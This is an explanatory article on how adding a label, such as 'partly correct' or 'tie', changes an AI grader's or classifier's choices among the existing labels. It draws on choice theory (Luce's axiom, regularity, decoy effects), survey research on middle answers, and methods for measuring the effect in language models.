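# How adding a label changes an AI grader's or classifier's choices among the other labels

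## What should stay the same when a label is added to the list?

Many AI systems answer by picking from a fixed list. A language model that marks exam answers chooses "correct" or "incorrect", a classifier files a customer's message under one of several topics, and a chatbot asked how confident it is chooses a point on a scale. The list for one question is called the label set, or menu. Menu dependence means that adding or removing one label changes the choice among the others. Economists and psychologists have looked for it in people since the 1950s, mostly by studying choices among gambles or among consumer goods, and their tests apply to machines with hardly any change.

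A grader is a language model that judges answers, also called an LLM judge. Suppose a grader starts with two labels, "correct" and "incorrect", and its operator then adds "partly correct". The two original labels are now the outer labels, and "partly correct" is a middle label. A middle label is an added label that lies between the outer ones or, like "tie", lets the grader avoid choosing between them.

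Some answers will move to "partly correct", which is why the operator added it. An answer that moves from one outer label to the other, such as from "incorrect" to "correct", is a crossover. Choice theory has separate tests for whether adding a label can cause crossovers, whether it can make "correct" more likely than before, and whether the balance between "correct" and "incorrect" should stay exactly the same. These tests differ a good deal in how strict they are and in how well people pass them.

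### How a model picks a label

Most graders write their label as text. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, drawing one, adding it to the text and repeating. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes this process formally. Because the label is drawn at random, a grader that answers "correct" may answer "incorrect" when it gets the identical request again. An operator can estimate the probability of each label by sending the request many times and counting the answers, or can read the token probabilities if the provider exposes them.

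A decision model takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, point out that customers of hosted decision models set thresholds on these probabilities, log them and compare them across calls, and so assume that each option's probability depends only on the text and that option. If it also depends on the other options, a threshold of 0.8 doesn't mean the same thing for a list of two as for a list of three.

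To follow the balance between two labels, researchers use the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

L = ln( P(correct) / P(incorrect) )

The log-odds, L, are measured in nats. L is 0 when the two old labels are equally probable, and 0.41 when their probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, a ratio of 1.5. Adding 0.69 to L doubles the ratio, whatever its starting value. L is useful because raw percentages combine the probability lost to the new label with any shift between the old ones. If P(correct) drops from 0.60 to 0.48 when "partly correct" is added, the new label may only have taken the same fraction of probability from each old label. In that case L stays the same, because it changes only when the ratio between the two old labels changes.

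### Three tests

Contraction consistency is the mildest. The economist Amartya Sen called it property alpha: a label chosen from a longer list must also be the choice from any shorter list that contains it. Write c(T) for the grader's pick from list T. Then

if c(T) = a, and a is on the shorter list S, then c(S) = a.

If a grader picks "correct" from "correct", "partly correct" and "incorrect", it should also pick "correct" when "partly correct" is removed, just as the tallest pupil in a school is also the tallest in her own class. It follows that when "partly correct" is added to the other two labels, the grader should either keep its original choice or move to the new label, but not switch between "incorrect" and "correct".

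This rule assumes a chooser who gives the same answer every time, and people don't. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, review experiments in which participants saw the same pair of gambles twice and changed their choice about 25 percent of the time. In one study, 53 people faced the same hundred choices in each of five sessions, and none of them repeated all their first-session answers in the second. A language model that samples its verdict can also give different answers to the same question. A single crossover therefore proves little, and tests based on probabilities are more useful.

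Regularity is the first of those. Adding a label m to a list S must never raise the probability of a label that was already there:

P(a | S ∪ {m}) ≤ P(a | S), for every a in S.

Under regularity, a grader that marked an answer "correct" 60 times in 100 can do so 60 times or fewer once "partly correct" is available, but not 65 times. If a grader always gives the same verdict for the same answer and list of labels, every probability is 0 or 1, and regularity and contraction consistency are the same rule.

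The strictest test is independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA, in the form that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave it in 1959. Each label has a positive strength v that does not depend on the list, and its probability is its share of the total:

P(a | S) = v_a / (sum of v_b over all labels b in S).

The ratio of two labels' probabilities is v_a / v_b, because both are divided by the same total, which cancels. This ratio doesn't depend on which other labels are on the list, so adding a label doesn't change the odds or log-odds between "correct" and "incorrect".

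What happens to the probabilities themselves? Call the old total V. After the operator adds m, the total is V + v_m, and

P(a | S ∪ {m}) = v_a / (V + v_m) = P(a | S) × V / (V + v_m) = P(a | S) × (1 − P(m)),

where P(m) is the new label's probability on the longer list. Every old label shrinks by the same factor. If "correct" stood at 0.60 and "incorrect" at 0.40, and "partly correct" takes 0.20, the old labels go to 0.48 and 0.32. Since 1 − P(m) is never above 1, no old label can gain, and so anything that satisfies IIA satisfies regularity too. The reverse fails: a grader that goes from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 has respected regularity and doubled the odds.

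Luce also stated his axiom as a choice in two stages. The probability of picking "correct" from three labels equals the probability of picking either of the outer two, times the probability of picking "correct" when only those two are available. With the numbers above, that is 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. An operator can therefore run the grader with three labels, discard every "partly correct", rescale the rest to add up to 1, and check whether the result matches the two-label run, as it should under IIA.

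In 1977, Luce called his axiom "a canon of probabilistic rationality", and a theorem in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2020) partly supports him. It shows that a chooser satisfies the axiom exactly when two conditions hold. The first is that the options with any chance of being chosen follow the ordinary rule of consistent choice, which includes contraction consistency. The second is that the probabilities on a shorter list are the conditional probabilities from the longer one, obtained by removing the missing options and rescaling the rest. A critic can accept the first condition as a requirement of rationality and still ask why a chooser should have to meet the second, which is what the dispute over IIA is mostly about.

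Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also give the exponential form of Luce's formula, in which v_a = e^α(a) for some score α. This is the softmax, the usual last step in turning a network's scores into probabilities. A system that scores each label independently of the others and then applies a softmax always satisfies IIA. A language model given the whole list in its prompt is not guaranteed to satisfy it, because each score can depend on all the labels.

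Arrow's condition of the same name, from voting theory, applies to a group rather than a single chooser. It requires the group's ranking of two candidates to depend only on how its members rank those two.

Regularity rules out crossovers in a grader that never varies, but if the grader does vary, an operator who keeps only the most probable label can still see one. Suppose a grader labels an answer "incorrect" with probability 0.55 and "correct" with probability 0.45. Adding "partly correct" takes 0.20 from "incorrect", leaving 0.35 for "incorrect", 0.45 for "correct" and 0.20 for "partly correct". Regularity holds because neither original label has gained probability. But the top label has changed from "incorrect" to "correct", so the top labels taken by themselves break contraction consistency. Luce's axiom rules out this kind of crossover because, under it, adding a label multiplies the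 original labels' probabilities by a common factor, which keeps them in the same order.

Psychologists often test only that last property, that the order of two options stays the same when the other options change. Rieskamp and colleagues prefer this weaker version of IIA because a slight change in strength of preference is enough to alter the ratio, while a change of order is harder to dismiss. They also write that IIA and regularity have no logical connection. That is true of the ordering version, so it doesn't contradict the derivation above, which uses the ratio.

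### The trouble with copies

The economist Gerard Debreu gave a well-known early counterexample to IIA in 1960, which Rieskamp and colleagues retell. A music lover is choosing between a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony and one of the Debussy quartet, and is more likely to take the Beethoven. The shop then adds a second recording of the Eighth, by the same orchestra under another conductor. We wouldn't expect this to make the Debussy less attractive. The two Beethoven recordings would probably divide the Beethoven purchases between them, and the Debussy may become the most likely single purchase. Transport economists use a similar example, in which a commuter who can take a car or a blue bus is also offered a red bus.

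An added label that means the same as one already on the list is a clone. Suppose option A has probability 0.60 and option B has 0.40, and an exact copy of B is added. Under Luce's formula, the three options have strengths 3, 2 and 2, so their probabilities become 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. Elimination by aspects, the rival theory that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1972, keeps A's probability at 0.60.

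| | Before the copy | Luce | Elimination by aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Copy of B | none | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Log-odds, A against B | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Log-odds, A against B and its copy together | 0.41 | −0.29 | 0.41 |

Suppose a paraphrase of label B is added, and the model is as likely to choose it as the original B. If the log-odds of A against the original B stay the same, the log-odds of A against B in either form fall by 0.69 nats. If the log-odds of A against B in either form stay the same, the log-odds of A against the original B rise by 0.69 nats. Rajput and colleagues add a paraphrase of a label to test which theory a model follows.

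Suppose an answer has a 0.60 chance of "correct" and a 0.40 chance of "incorrect", and the operator adds the label "wrong". Luce's rule gives a bad result here: the chance of a pass drops to 0.43, so the answer fails more often than not because the list has gained a synonym. Elimination by aspects keeps the chance of a pass at 0.60, but it can change the top label. If the operator adds "right" instead of "wrong", the 0.60 splits into 0.30 and 0.30, and "incorrect" becomes the top label at 0.40, even though the two passing labels still total 0.60. Luce's rule would have kept "correct" ahead of "incorrect", at 0.375 against 0.25. Operators should not put synonyms on a list, but it is less obvious how far "partly correct" overlaps in meaning with "incorrect" or "correct".

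Elimination by aspects gets its result from a specific process. Every option has a set of aspects, each with a weight. The chooser's attention lands on one aspect, with a probability proportional to its weight, and every option that lacks it drops out. The process repeats until one option is left. With three options A, B and C, the probability of A is

P(A) = [ u(a) + u(ab) × P(A from {A, B}) + u(ac) × P(A from {A, C}) ] / K,

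where u(a) is the weight of what only A has, u(ab) the weight of what A shares with B alone, u(ac) the same for C, and K the total weight of all the aspects that tell the options apart. In the clone case A's own aspects weigh 0.60. B and its copy share aspects that weigh 0.40 and have nothing else. So attention lands on something of A's with probability 0.60 and the choice is over. Otherwise A drops out, and B and its copy toss a coin for the remaining 0.40. For the commuter, attention goes either to convenience, which eliminates both buses, or to the environment, which eliminates the car.

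Copies also cause problems when people fit Luce's formula to human data, as AI developers routinely do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators pick the better of several responses, a reward model learns scores from their picks, and developers then train a chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. The usual reward model assumes Luce's formula. Xu and colleagues argue that this assumption is wrong for text in general, because almost any message has others that are practically equivalent to it. In their toy example, people name a favorite pet from "dog", "cat" and "feline", and half of them are dog lovers. The sensible split is a half for "dog" and a quarter each for "cat" and "feline", but Luce's formula with equal strengths gives each word a third.

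In their experiment, each query had one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, two OpenAI models of the time with recognizably different styles. The learned scores ranked GPT-3.5 higher even when a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4. For example, if 70 percent of annotators prefer the GPT-4 style and split evenly among the three GPT-4 responses, each of those gets about 23 percent, and the single GPT-3.5 response wins with 30 percent. The fault doesn't show when each query has only two responses, one from each model.

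### Similarity, decoys and compromises

In what Tversky called the similarity effect, a new option takes most of its share from the options that resemble it. Clones are the limiting case. The effect violates Luce's IIA because the old options' shares no longer fall by a common factor, but it doesn't violate regularity because no old option's share rises. If the new option resembles the previous top choice, another old option can become the top choice, as in Debreu's record shop, and then the ordering version of IIA fails too.

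The similarity effect can appear in a group even when every member's choices satisfy IIA. Rieskamp and colleagues give the example of a luxury car and a cheap one with equal market shares, where half the buyers care most about price. A second cheap car comes out and takes its customers from the first cheap car. The luxury car keeps its share while the first cheap car loses some, so the market as a whole violates IIA.

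Adding a label can also shift the totals over a set of exam answers while the odds between the original labels stay the same on every answer. Suppose a grader gives one answer a probability of 0.90 for "correct" and 0.10 for "incorrect", and gives another the reverse, so each label totals 1.00. Adding "partly correct" takes nothing from the first answer and half the probability of each label on the second, leaving 0.05 for "correct" and 0.45 for "incorrect". The totals are now 0.95 for "correct" and 0.55 for "incorrect". IIA has to be tested item by item, because an operator who looked only at the totals would report a large shift toward "correct" even though the grader satisfies Luce's choice axiom on every answer.

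Regularity took longer to refute. In 1977, Luce wrote that it was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had refuted. People had already thought of exceptions by then. For example, a diner who refuses on principle to order the most expensive dish could order it once the restaurant added a more expensive one. The diner in this example gets information from the menu, and the next section discusses whether a grader likewise gets information from a middle label.

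Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, wanted to show that regularity can fail without a special rule of that kind. They used a decoy, an option plainly worse than one of the existing options (the target) but not plainly worse than the other (the competitor). Rieskamp and colleagues illustrate it with laptops. One weighs 6 pounds and has a 15-inch screen, another weighs 3 pounds and has a 13-inch screen, and the decoy weighs 3.5 pounds and has a 13-inch screen. The 3-pound laptop is lighter than the decoy and otherwise the same, so nobody has a reason to buy the decoy. But more people buy the 3-pound laptop when the decoy is in the shop, which is called the attraction effect.

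In the original experiment, 153 business students chose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets, each described by two attributes. Two weeks later, 93 of them chose again without the decoys. Excluding the 2 percent of choices where someone had picked the decoy, 109 choices differed between the two sessions. Of these changes, 63 percent favored the target when the decoy was present and 37 percent favored the competitor. If students had switched at random, the changes should have split about equally. The target's overall share was 56 percent with the decoy and 53 percent without it. This effect was small, and only marginally significant under a stricter count that treated a choice of the decoy as a loss for the target.

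Huber and colleagues attribute the weak result to students remembering and repeating their earlier choices. The differences were larger when they compared different groups of students. One car's share was 44 percent without a decoy and 66 percent with one.

The attraction effect violates regularity, and therefore IIA. It also contradicts elimination by aspects, because that theory, like Luce's, implies regularity. A student who would choose the competitor from the pair but chooses the target from the set of three violates contraction consistency.

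Later researchers found the effect with gambles, job applicants and political candidates. *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) cites studies in which participants still showed it when they played one of their chosen gambles for real money. But the effect typically doesn't appear when people taste the drink or see a photograph of the hotel room instead of reading a number. It seems strongest for options that consist of a few numbers side by side.

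Huber and colleagues also point out that if nobody picks the added option, the old options' shares still sum to 1, so any movement between them raises at least one share and counts as a violation of regularity. Because chance alone will produce such movements, they predicted the direction of the shift in advance. The equivalent for a model is to compare any shift with its run-to-run noise, the variation between identical requests.

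Simonson added the compromise effect. Suppose people are choosing between two cameras, one better and more expensive than the other. Adding a third that is either better and more expensive than both, or worse and cheaper than both, puts one of the original two in the middle, and people then choose that one more often relative to the other. Simonson's explanation is that people who are unsure what they want pick the option they can best defend. The middle option limits how wrong they can be if they, or whoever will judge them, turn out to care mostly about price or mostly about quality. Consistent with this, the effect tended to be stronger among participants who expected to justify their choices to others.

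The compromise effect always breaks Luce's test, because the odds between the two original cameras change. It breaks regularity only if the middle option's own share rises. The new camera is close to the middle option and takes some of its customers, so Simonson predicted only that the middle option would gain relative to the other original, and left open whether its own share would rise or fall. Rieskamp and colleagues classify the compromise effect, like the similarity effect, as a failure of IIA, and count only the decoy effects as violations of regularity.

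The compromise effect does not apply well to adding "partly correct". In the camera experiments, an existing option gained because adding a more extreme one made it the middle option. Here the new label is itself the middle one, so a preference for compromise would make it popular but would have no obvious effect on the odds between "correct" and "incorrect". The matching case is adding "completely incorrect" at the far end. "Incorrect" would then be the middle label, and a grader with a human-like preference for the middle would favor it over "correct" more than before.

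Decoys in the strict sense are also rare on a list of grades, since no grade is just a worse version of another. (The later discussion of causes covers experiments with decoys on language models.) Rieskamp and colleagues conclude that people are likely to respect regularity once plainly inferior options are removed, and that violations of IIA are less common only where the options are about equally similar to each other. By that standard, it is fair to expect a grader to respect regularity. IIA is harder to satisfy because "partly correct" is seldom equally close to "correct" and "incorrect". It competes mainly with "correct" when an answer has one small slip, and mainly with "incorrect" when an answer has one lucky guess.

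## When is it reasonable for a middle label to change the balance between the others?

Luce's test assumes that an added label doesn't affect the choice between the old ones, but a middle label usually does. When the only labels are "correct" and "incorrect", the grader has to put a half-right answer under one of them. Adding "partly correct" lets the grader put such answers there instead. If most of them were under "correct", that label should lose the most answers, and the odds of "correct" against "incorrect" should fall. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls a yes-or-no rating task underspecified when a rater could reasonably give either answer, and shows that a "Maybe" option can fix this.

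Adding a middle label doesn't change the exam answers, so an answer that was wrong before is still wrong. If an operator explains every shift as half-right answers moving to the new label, no result could count against the grader. The operator needs some way to separate those moves from any change in how the grader treats the remaining answers.

### Four kinds of middle label

How much a middle label should take from each side depends on what it means, and operators use at least four kinds.

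"Partly correct" falls between "correct" and "incorrect" on a scale, so it should take the answers of middling quality. The grader's earlier strictness determines which label they come from. They will come mainly from "incorrect" if the grader failed anything short of perfect, and mainly from "correct" if it passed anything with some merit.

A "tie" label lets a grader say that it has no preference between two responses, A and B. Without that label, it has to pick a winner even when it is indifferent. If it splits those ties evenly, adding the label should remove equal numbers of wins from A and B, not equal proportions, so the ratio between them can change. Suppose A won 60 comparisons and B won 40, and 20 of the 100 were really ties that the grader had split 10 and 10. With the new label, A has 50 wins, B has 30, and there are 20 ties, so the odds of A over B rise from 1.5 to 1.67. If the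 grader had instead given every tie to the response it read first, all 20 would come from the first response's wins.

The label "conflicting" describes the evidence. A grader that checks claims against documents can use it when one reliable source supports a claim and another contradicts it. If two newspapers disagree about whether the mayor resigned in May, one of them is wrong, so the label doesn't mean the claim is half true. With only two labels, the grader chose the one that matched the source it gave more weight. Adding "conflicting" moves the claim out of that label.

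A grader uses "cannot assess" to abstain, for example when the answer is cut off or the grader lacks the reference material. Neither problem puts the answer between correct and incorrect. If the grader used to mark answers it couldn't assess as "incorrect", nearly all the answers that move to the new label should come from "incorrect".

People don't always distinguish these meanings. *Middle alternatives revisited* examines whether survey respondents use "neither agree nor disagree" to mean "I don't know". Question designers suspect that a midpoint attracts both people with no opinion and people who lean one way but don't want to work out which. A grader could likewise use "partly correct" for answers it can't assess, especially if the list has no separate label for them.

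### The threshold grader

A threshold grader gives each answer a score x on a hidden scale and cuts the scale into labels. With two labels it needs one cutoff, t:

"correct" if x ≥ t, "incorrect" if x < t.

With three labels it needs a low cutoff l and a high cutoff h:

"correct" if x ≥ h, "partly correct" if l ≤ x < h, "incorrect" if x < l.

If the old cutoff t lies between the new cutoffs l and h, or equals one of them, adding the middle label can't move an answer from "correct" to "incorrect" or the reverse. Any answer that scores at least h also scores at least t, so it was already "correct" on the shorter list. Similarly, any answer that scores below l also scores below t, so it was already "incorrect". But if h drops below t, answers that score between them change from "incorrect" to "correct", and if l rises above t, answers that score between them change from "correct" to "incorrect".

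Suppose a grader marks 60 of 100 answers "correct" and 40 "incorrect". The operator then adds "partly correct", and the grader gives 30 of the answers that label. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Partly correct | Odds, correct to incorrect | Crossovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels | 60 | 40 | none | 1.50 | |
| Proportional grader | 42 | 28 | 30 | 1.50 | 0 |
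| Threshold grader | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Third grader | 46 | 24 | 30 | 1.92 | 8 |

The proportional grader moves 30 percent of each outer label to the middle label, 18 answers from "correct" and 12 from "incorrect", as IIA predicts. The threshold grader keeps its old cutoff and adds a higher one, so all 30 answers come from the weaker ones it used to label "correct". Its odds of "correct" to "incorrect" fall by half, a shift of −0.69 nats, which would show up as a large failure of IIA in a test on the totals.

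The threshold grader has made no mistake. Its 40 "incorrect" answers are the same 40 as before, and its 30 "correct" answers all passed before. It violates Luce's two-stage rule only in the totals. The rule holds for every single answer: the calculation is 1 × 1 = 1 for an answer that stays "correct" and 0 × 1 = 0 for one that moves to "partly correct".

The third grader moved 22 answers from "correct" to "partly correct", 8 from "incorrect" to "partly correct", and 8 from "incorrect" to "correct". The last 8 break both regularity and contraction consistency, because their probability of "correct" went from 0 to 1. This can't be seen in the totals, where both outer labels shrank, as regularity requires, and the odds changed less than the threshold grader's. The totals would be the same if 14 answers had moved from "correct" to "partly correct", 16 had moved from "incorrect" to "partly correct",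 and none had crossed between the outer labels. Even if we assume that no answer crossed from "correct" to "incorrect", totals of 46, 24 and 30 fit any number of crossovers from 0 to 16. To find the crossovers, the operator has to compare the two labels of each answer.

If "correct" means the same thing on both lists, the grader must have mislabeled each of the 8 answers at least once. Both verdicts on each answer could be right only if "correct" became more lenient when "partly correct" was added, but the added label gives a grader reason to be stricter. The crossovers may still be run-to-run noise if the grader samples its verdicts and two identical runs with the short list also disagree on about 8 answers.

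Most graders do vary, and then a threshold grader fails IIA on individual answers too. Suppose the score is an average s plus random noise, and the noise follows the logistic curve, so that on the short list

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(t − s)).

For an answer with an average score of 1, replacing a cutoff at 0 with cutoffs at −0.5 and 0.5 lowers the probability of "correct" from 0.73 to 0.62 and of "incorrect" from 0.27 to 0.18. "Incorrect" loses about a third of its probability and "correct" only 15 percent, because when an answer this good scores below 0, it tends to score only just below. The log-odds of "correct" against "incorrect" rise from 1.00 to 1.23. For an answer with an average score of −1 they fall from −1.00 to −1.23, and for an answer with an average score of 0 they stay at 0. So even a symmetrical middle label can make a sound grader look more decided about every answer except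 the borderline ones. Regularity still holds on every answer, because the old cutoff lies between the new ones and so neither original label can gain probability. That makes regularity a fairer test of this grader than IIA.

### What a grader can learn from the list

One reason a grader might move its cutoffs when a label is added is that the list of labels carries information about what each label means. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argued that nobody can judge whether a set of choices is consistent without considering something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. He developed the argument further in 1997.

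Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu retell his examples in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (2009). A guest at a party sees a tray with several pears and one apple, and politely takes a pear. If there had been a second apple, he would have taken an apple. In another example, a man invites a woman he has just met to have coffee with him, and she accepts. He then adds that they could also smoke marijuana together, and she goes home. Luce and Howard Raiffa gave a similar example in 1957, two years before Luce published his axiom. A customer offered steak or fish orders the fish. When the waiter returns to say that the kitchen also has snails and frog's legs, the customer changes his order to steak. In his experience, only good restaurants serve snails and frog's legs, and he trusts only a good restaurant to cook a steak.

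All three people break contraction consistency, but none of them seems irrational once we know their reasons. Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish two sorts of reason. The guest has a menu-dependent criterion, because nobody can state the rule "don't take the last one of its kind" without mentioning what else is on the tray. The customer wants a well-cooked steak and the woman wants respectable company. Neither criterion depends on the menu, but both people use the menu as evidence about whether an option meets it.

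A grader offered "partly correct" is mostly in the customer's position. The labels "correct" and "incorrect" alone don't show whether an answer with a small slip should pass. Adding "partly correct" gives the grader reason to read "correct" as fully correct and "incorrect" as wholly incorrect, so the cutoff for "correct" goes up and the cutoff for "incorrect" goes down. Both labels become narrower and lose answers to the middle. The odds of "correct" against "incorrect" may rise or fall, depending on how many answers were near each cutoff, but a narrower "correct" cannot include an answer that the broader one excluded.

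Sen's argument can therefore justify a large change in the odds, but it does little to justify the third grader's 8 crossovers. It could justify them only if the new label gave the grader information about the task beyond the label's own place on the scale, and the words "partly correct" alone do not. If the operator instead added "correct, but not in French", the grader would learn that the exam is in French, much as the diner learns from the menu in the steak example. It could then properly change its grade to "correct" for an answer it had failed for being in French. But this would also suggest that the original instructions left out something important, and the operator would do better to add it there.

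A grader's criteria might depend on the menu of labels. Like the polite guest, a grader might avoid the ends of any list, and so be reluctant to choose "incorrect" until "completely incorrect" appeared below it. The guest has a good reason for his rule, because other people want fruit. It is hard to think of a good reason for the grader's, because its job is to report how good the answer is, and that doesn't depend on how many labels the operator provided. Sen asks us to judge consistency by the purpose of the choice. The operator usually knows the grader's purpose, and so has firmer grounds for calling a crossover a mistake than an economist has for criticizing a diner.

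There is also a risk of excusing too much. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that the awkward examples become consistent again if each option is described together with the menu it came from. "Correct, from a list of two" and "correct, from a list of three" then count as different options, unless the two choices are the same in every respect that matters to the chooser. But if every change of menu counts as a change that matters, the consistency rules no longer forbid anything. Bhattacharyya and colleagues add that Sen's point still holds after this repair. Somebody still has to decide from the chooser's aims which differences matter.

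In an online forum exchange, *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?*, one participant argues that it is physically impossible to offer someone a menu without also leaking information. The other replies that the axiom still holds for a fixed state of knowledge, so someone who picks B from A, B and C would also pick B from A and B if they had already seen C. An operator can apply the same idea by giving the grader identical definitions in both runs and changing only whether "partly correct" is available. Any crossovers beyond run-to-run noise then can't be due to what the grader learned from the list.

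The definitions for such a test must also cover half-right answers. If "correct" means fully correct and "incorrect" means wholly incorrect, no label on the short list fits them. If the operator instead defines "incorrect" as anything short of fully correct, every "partly correct" answer counts as "incorrect" on the short list, and the new label's share should come entirely from "incorrect".

### Labels that overlap

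*JevBench* (Feng, 2026) uses this kind of prediction to test whether decision models give consistent probabilities for related questions. The benchmark applies IIA to an added option only if the options are disjoint, meaning that no case fits two of them.

For disjoint options, Feng derives independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) from ordinary probability. The model's output is the probability of each option given that the right answer is somewhere on the list. Suppose a company routes customer messages to billing or engineering, then adds an option that has nothing to do with the message. The list now covers more possibilities, but the relative chances of billing and engineering stay the same, as with any conditional probabilities.

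An option that overlaps an existing one refines it, and then a partition law applies: the parts have to add up to the old whole, and everything else stays put. If the grader used to pass half-right answers, so that "partly correct" is a slice of the old "correct", the law is

P(correct, long list) + P(partly correct, long list) = P(correct, short list)

P(incorrect, long list) = P(incorrect, short list).

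For the 100 answers, this gives 30 "correct", 40 "incorrect" and 30 "partly correct", which matches the threshold grader's result. If the instructions had put everything short of fully correct under "incorrect", the right result would be 60, 10 and 30, and the odds of "correct" to "incorrect" would rise to 6. Treating "partly correct" as disjoint from both labels gives the familiar 42, 28 and 30. A clone is a special case of the same law. If "wrong" is added as a clone of "incorrect", the two together should keep the share that "incorrect" had alone, as they do under elimination by aspects.

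Like IIA, the partition law implies regularity, since neither part of a split label can have a larger share than the original label had, and the other labels' shares stay the same. Under the law, if an operator adds "completely incorrect" at the bottom of the scale, the new label should take its share only from "incorrect". A grader that chooses "incorrect" more often because it is now in the middle therefore violates the law.

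"Partly correct" often takes answers from both sides of the old cutoff, which makes its effect on the balance hard to predict. If a grader originally marked 60 answers "correct" and 40 "incorrect", and the new label takes 30 without any answers moving between the original two, the result could range from 30 "correct" and 40 "incorrect" to 60 "correct" and 10 "incorrect", unless the instructions specify which answers the new label should take. The odds of "correct" to "incorrect" could therefore be anywhere from 0.75 to 6. An operator could make an exact prediction possible again by splitting the middle label in two, for example into "more right than wrong" and "more wrong than right". If the old cutoff was at the halfway point, "correct" and "more right than wrong" should then add up to the original 60.

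Some overlaps fall outside both laws. Feng excludes decoys from the tests because whatever fits a decoy also fits its target. "Partly correct" has the same problem if the grader reads it as "at least partly correct", which is also true of a perfect answer. It is a separate step on the scale only if it excludes fully correct answers.

Feng ran the tests on 21 openly released decision models, counting a test as passed if the probabilities were within 0.05 of the law. The average pass rate was 87 percent when the added option was off-topic, 67 percent when it nearly duplicated an existing option, 58 percent when a condition split an existing option in two, and 47 percent when the added option was a new level beyond the top of a scale. The cases are synthetic, and the tests probably differ in difficulty, since an off-topic option may attract so little probability that there is little to redistribute.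 A model can also pass the IIA tests by ignoring the text. If it gives each of four options 0.25 and each of five options 0.20, the ratios never change. This model violates the partition law, because an option and its near-duplicate together get 0.40 when they should get 0.25.

### What people do when a survey gains a middle answer

Survey researchers have faced the same question. According to *Response alternatives* (Schwarz et al., 1990), they usually treat the list of answers as a measuring device and expect it to have little influence as long as people can find an answer that expresses their opinion. A list without a middle answer may not meet that condition.

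*The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews the experiments, most of which used a split ballot, where comparable groups of people get different versions of a question. There is good evidence that a short list of answers forces some people to give opinions they don't hold. When interviewers asked about two proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of, 30 percent of respondents gave an opinion, compared with 10 percent or fewer when "no opinion" was explicitly offered as an answer.

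Presser and Schuman reported in 1980 that adding a middle answer to a question raised the share of neutral responses by between 10 and 20 percent. On questions with three possible answers (for, neutral and against), the extra neutral responses came from the two sides in proportion to their size, so the balance between "for" and "against" stayed the same. Earlier studies had found the same thing. The proportional grader, with 42, 28 and 30, follows this pattern.

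The result did not always replicate. Kalton, Roberts and Holt (1980), in *The Effects of Offering a Middle Response Option with Opinion Questions*, ran six split-ballot tests, and the neutral share rose by between 15 and 49 percent. Three of the tests used a three-point scale, and in two of those the balance between the sides changed. Offering a way to abstain has left the balance unchanged somewhat more consistently. When interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion, "don't know" responses typically rose by 20 to 25 percent, but in most cases the balance among the remaining answers was not significantly different.

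We'd expect a proportional result if the people who take the middle answer would otherwise have split in the same ratio as everyone else. That is plausible for people with no opinion, who may go along with the more popular side. It is less plausible when one side has far more lukewarm supporters than the other, and a shift in the balance would then be reasonable. So Presser and Schuman's finding makes proportionality a reasonable first guess for a new middle label, but the exceptions make it a poor standard for judging a grader.

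The balance between the other labels is not necessarily more accurate without a middle label. O'Muircheartaigh, Krosnick and Helic analyzed a 1992 Euro-Barometer experiment with statements about science and technology in *Middle Alternatives, Acquiescence, and the Quality of Questionnaire Data*. Offering a middle answer reduced random error in the responses and left their validity unchanged. *Middle Alternatives and Measurement Validity* (2020) reports from six telephone surveys that forcing people to pick a side lowered the quality of the data, for instance on questions where the middle answer would have been "about equally". If the same is true of graders, part of the shift after an operator adds a middle label comes from removing error that was in the old verdicts.

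Split-ballot experiments can't show whether anyone switched between "for" and "against", because each person answers only one version of the question. A proportional change in the totals could hide people who would have switched, just as the third grader's totals hide its 8 answers. If the same person answers both versions, they remember what they said the first time, as Huber and colleagues suspected their students did. With a language model, an operator can send the two lists in separate requests, so that the model can't see its other verdict, and compare the verdicts for each answer.

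## How is menu dependence measured in a model?

A grader's verdicts on the same answer may differ between the two lists because of the added label, the order of the labels, a change in the model behind the service, or chance. A sound test has to separate these causes.

### Setting up the requests

Rajput and colleagues tested Jev, a hosted decision model, on short texts such as messages to a bank. For each text, they tracked the right label, A, and the wrong label to which Jev gave the highest probability in a preliminary run, B. They didn't use that run's responses as measurements. If they had, B's measured probability would often have been high by luck and would have tended to fall in later requests, which would have looked like an effect of the added label. An operator studying borderline answers should pick them in a separate run for the same reason.

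Only the list of labels may change between the two conditions, while the text, the question, the label definitions and the model stay the same. Rajput and colleagues specified the model version in every request and would have stopped the run if another version had answered. They sent the requests in random order so that a gradual change in the service would affect both lists equally. They also repeated the short list at the end to look for such a change.

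Models often favor an option because of its position in the list. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, asked five language models to choose between pairs of answers to exam questions, and reversing the order of the pair changed the choice in 17 to 33 percent of cases. If "correct" came first on the short list and second on the long one, a position effect would look like a menu effect.

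Rajput and colleagues used every possible order of the labels, two for two labels and six for three. Their main comparison puts the added label last and averages the requests with A before B and those with B before A, so that any bias toward the first label cancels out. The other orders show whether the added label's position also matters. An operator who wants to keep "partly correct" between "correct" and "incorrect" can list the scale from top to bottom in half of the requests and from bottom to top in the other half, so that each outer label still comes first equally often.

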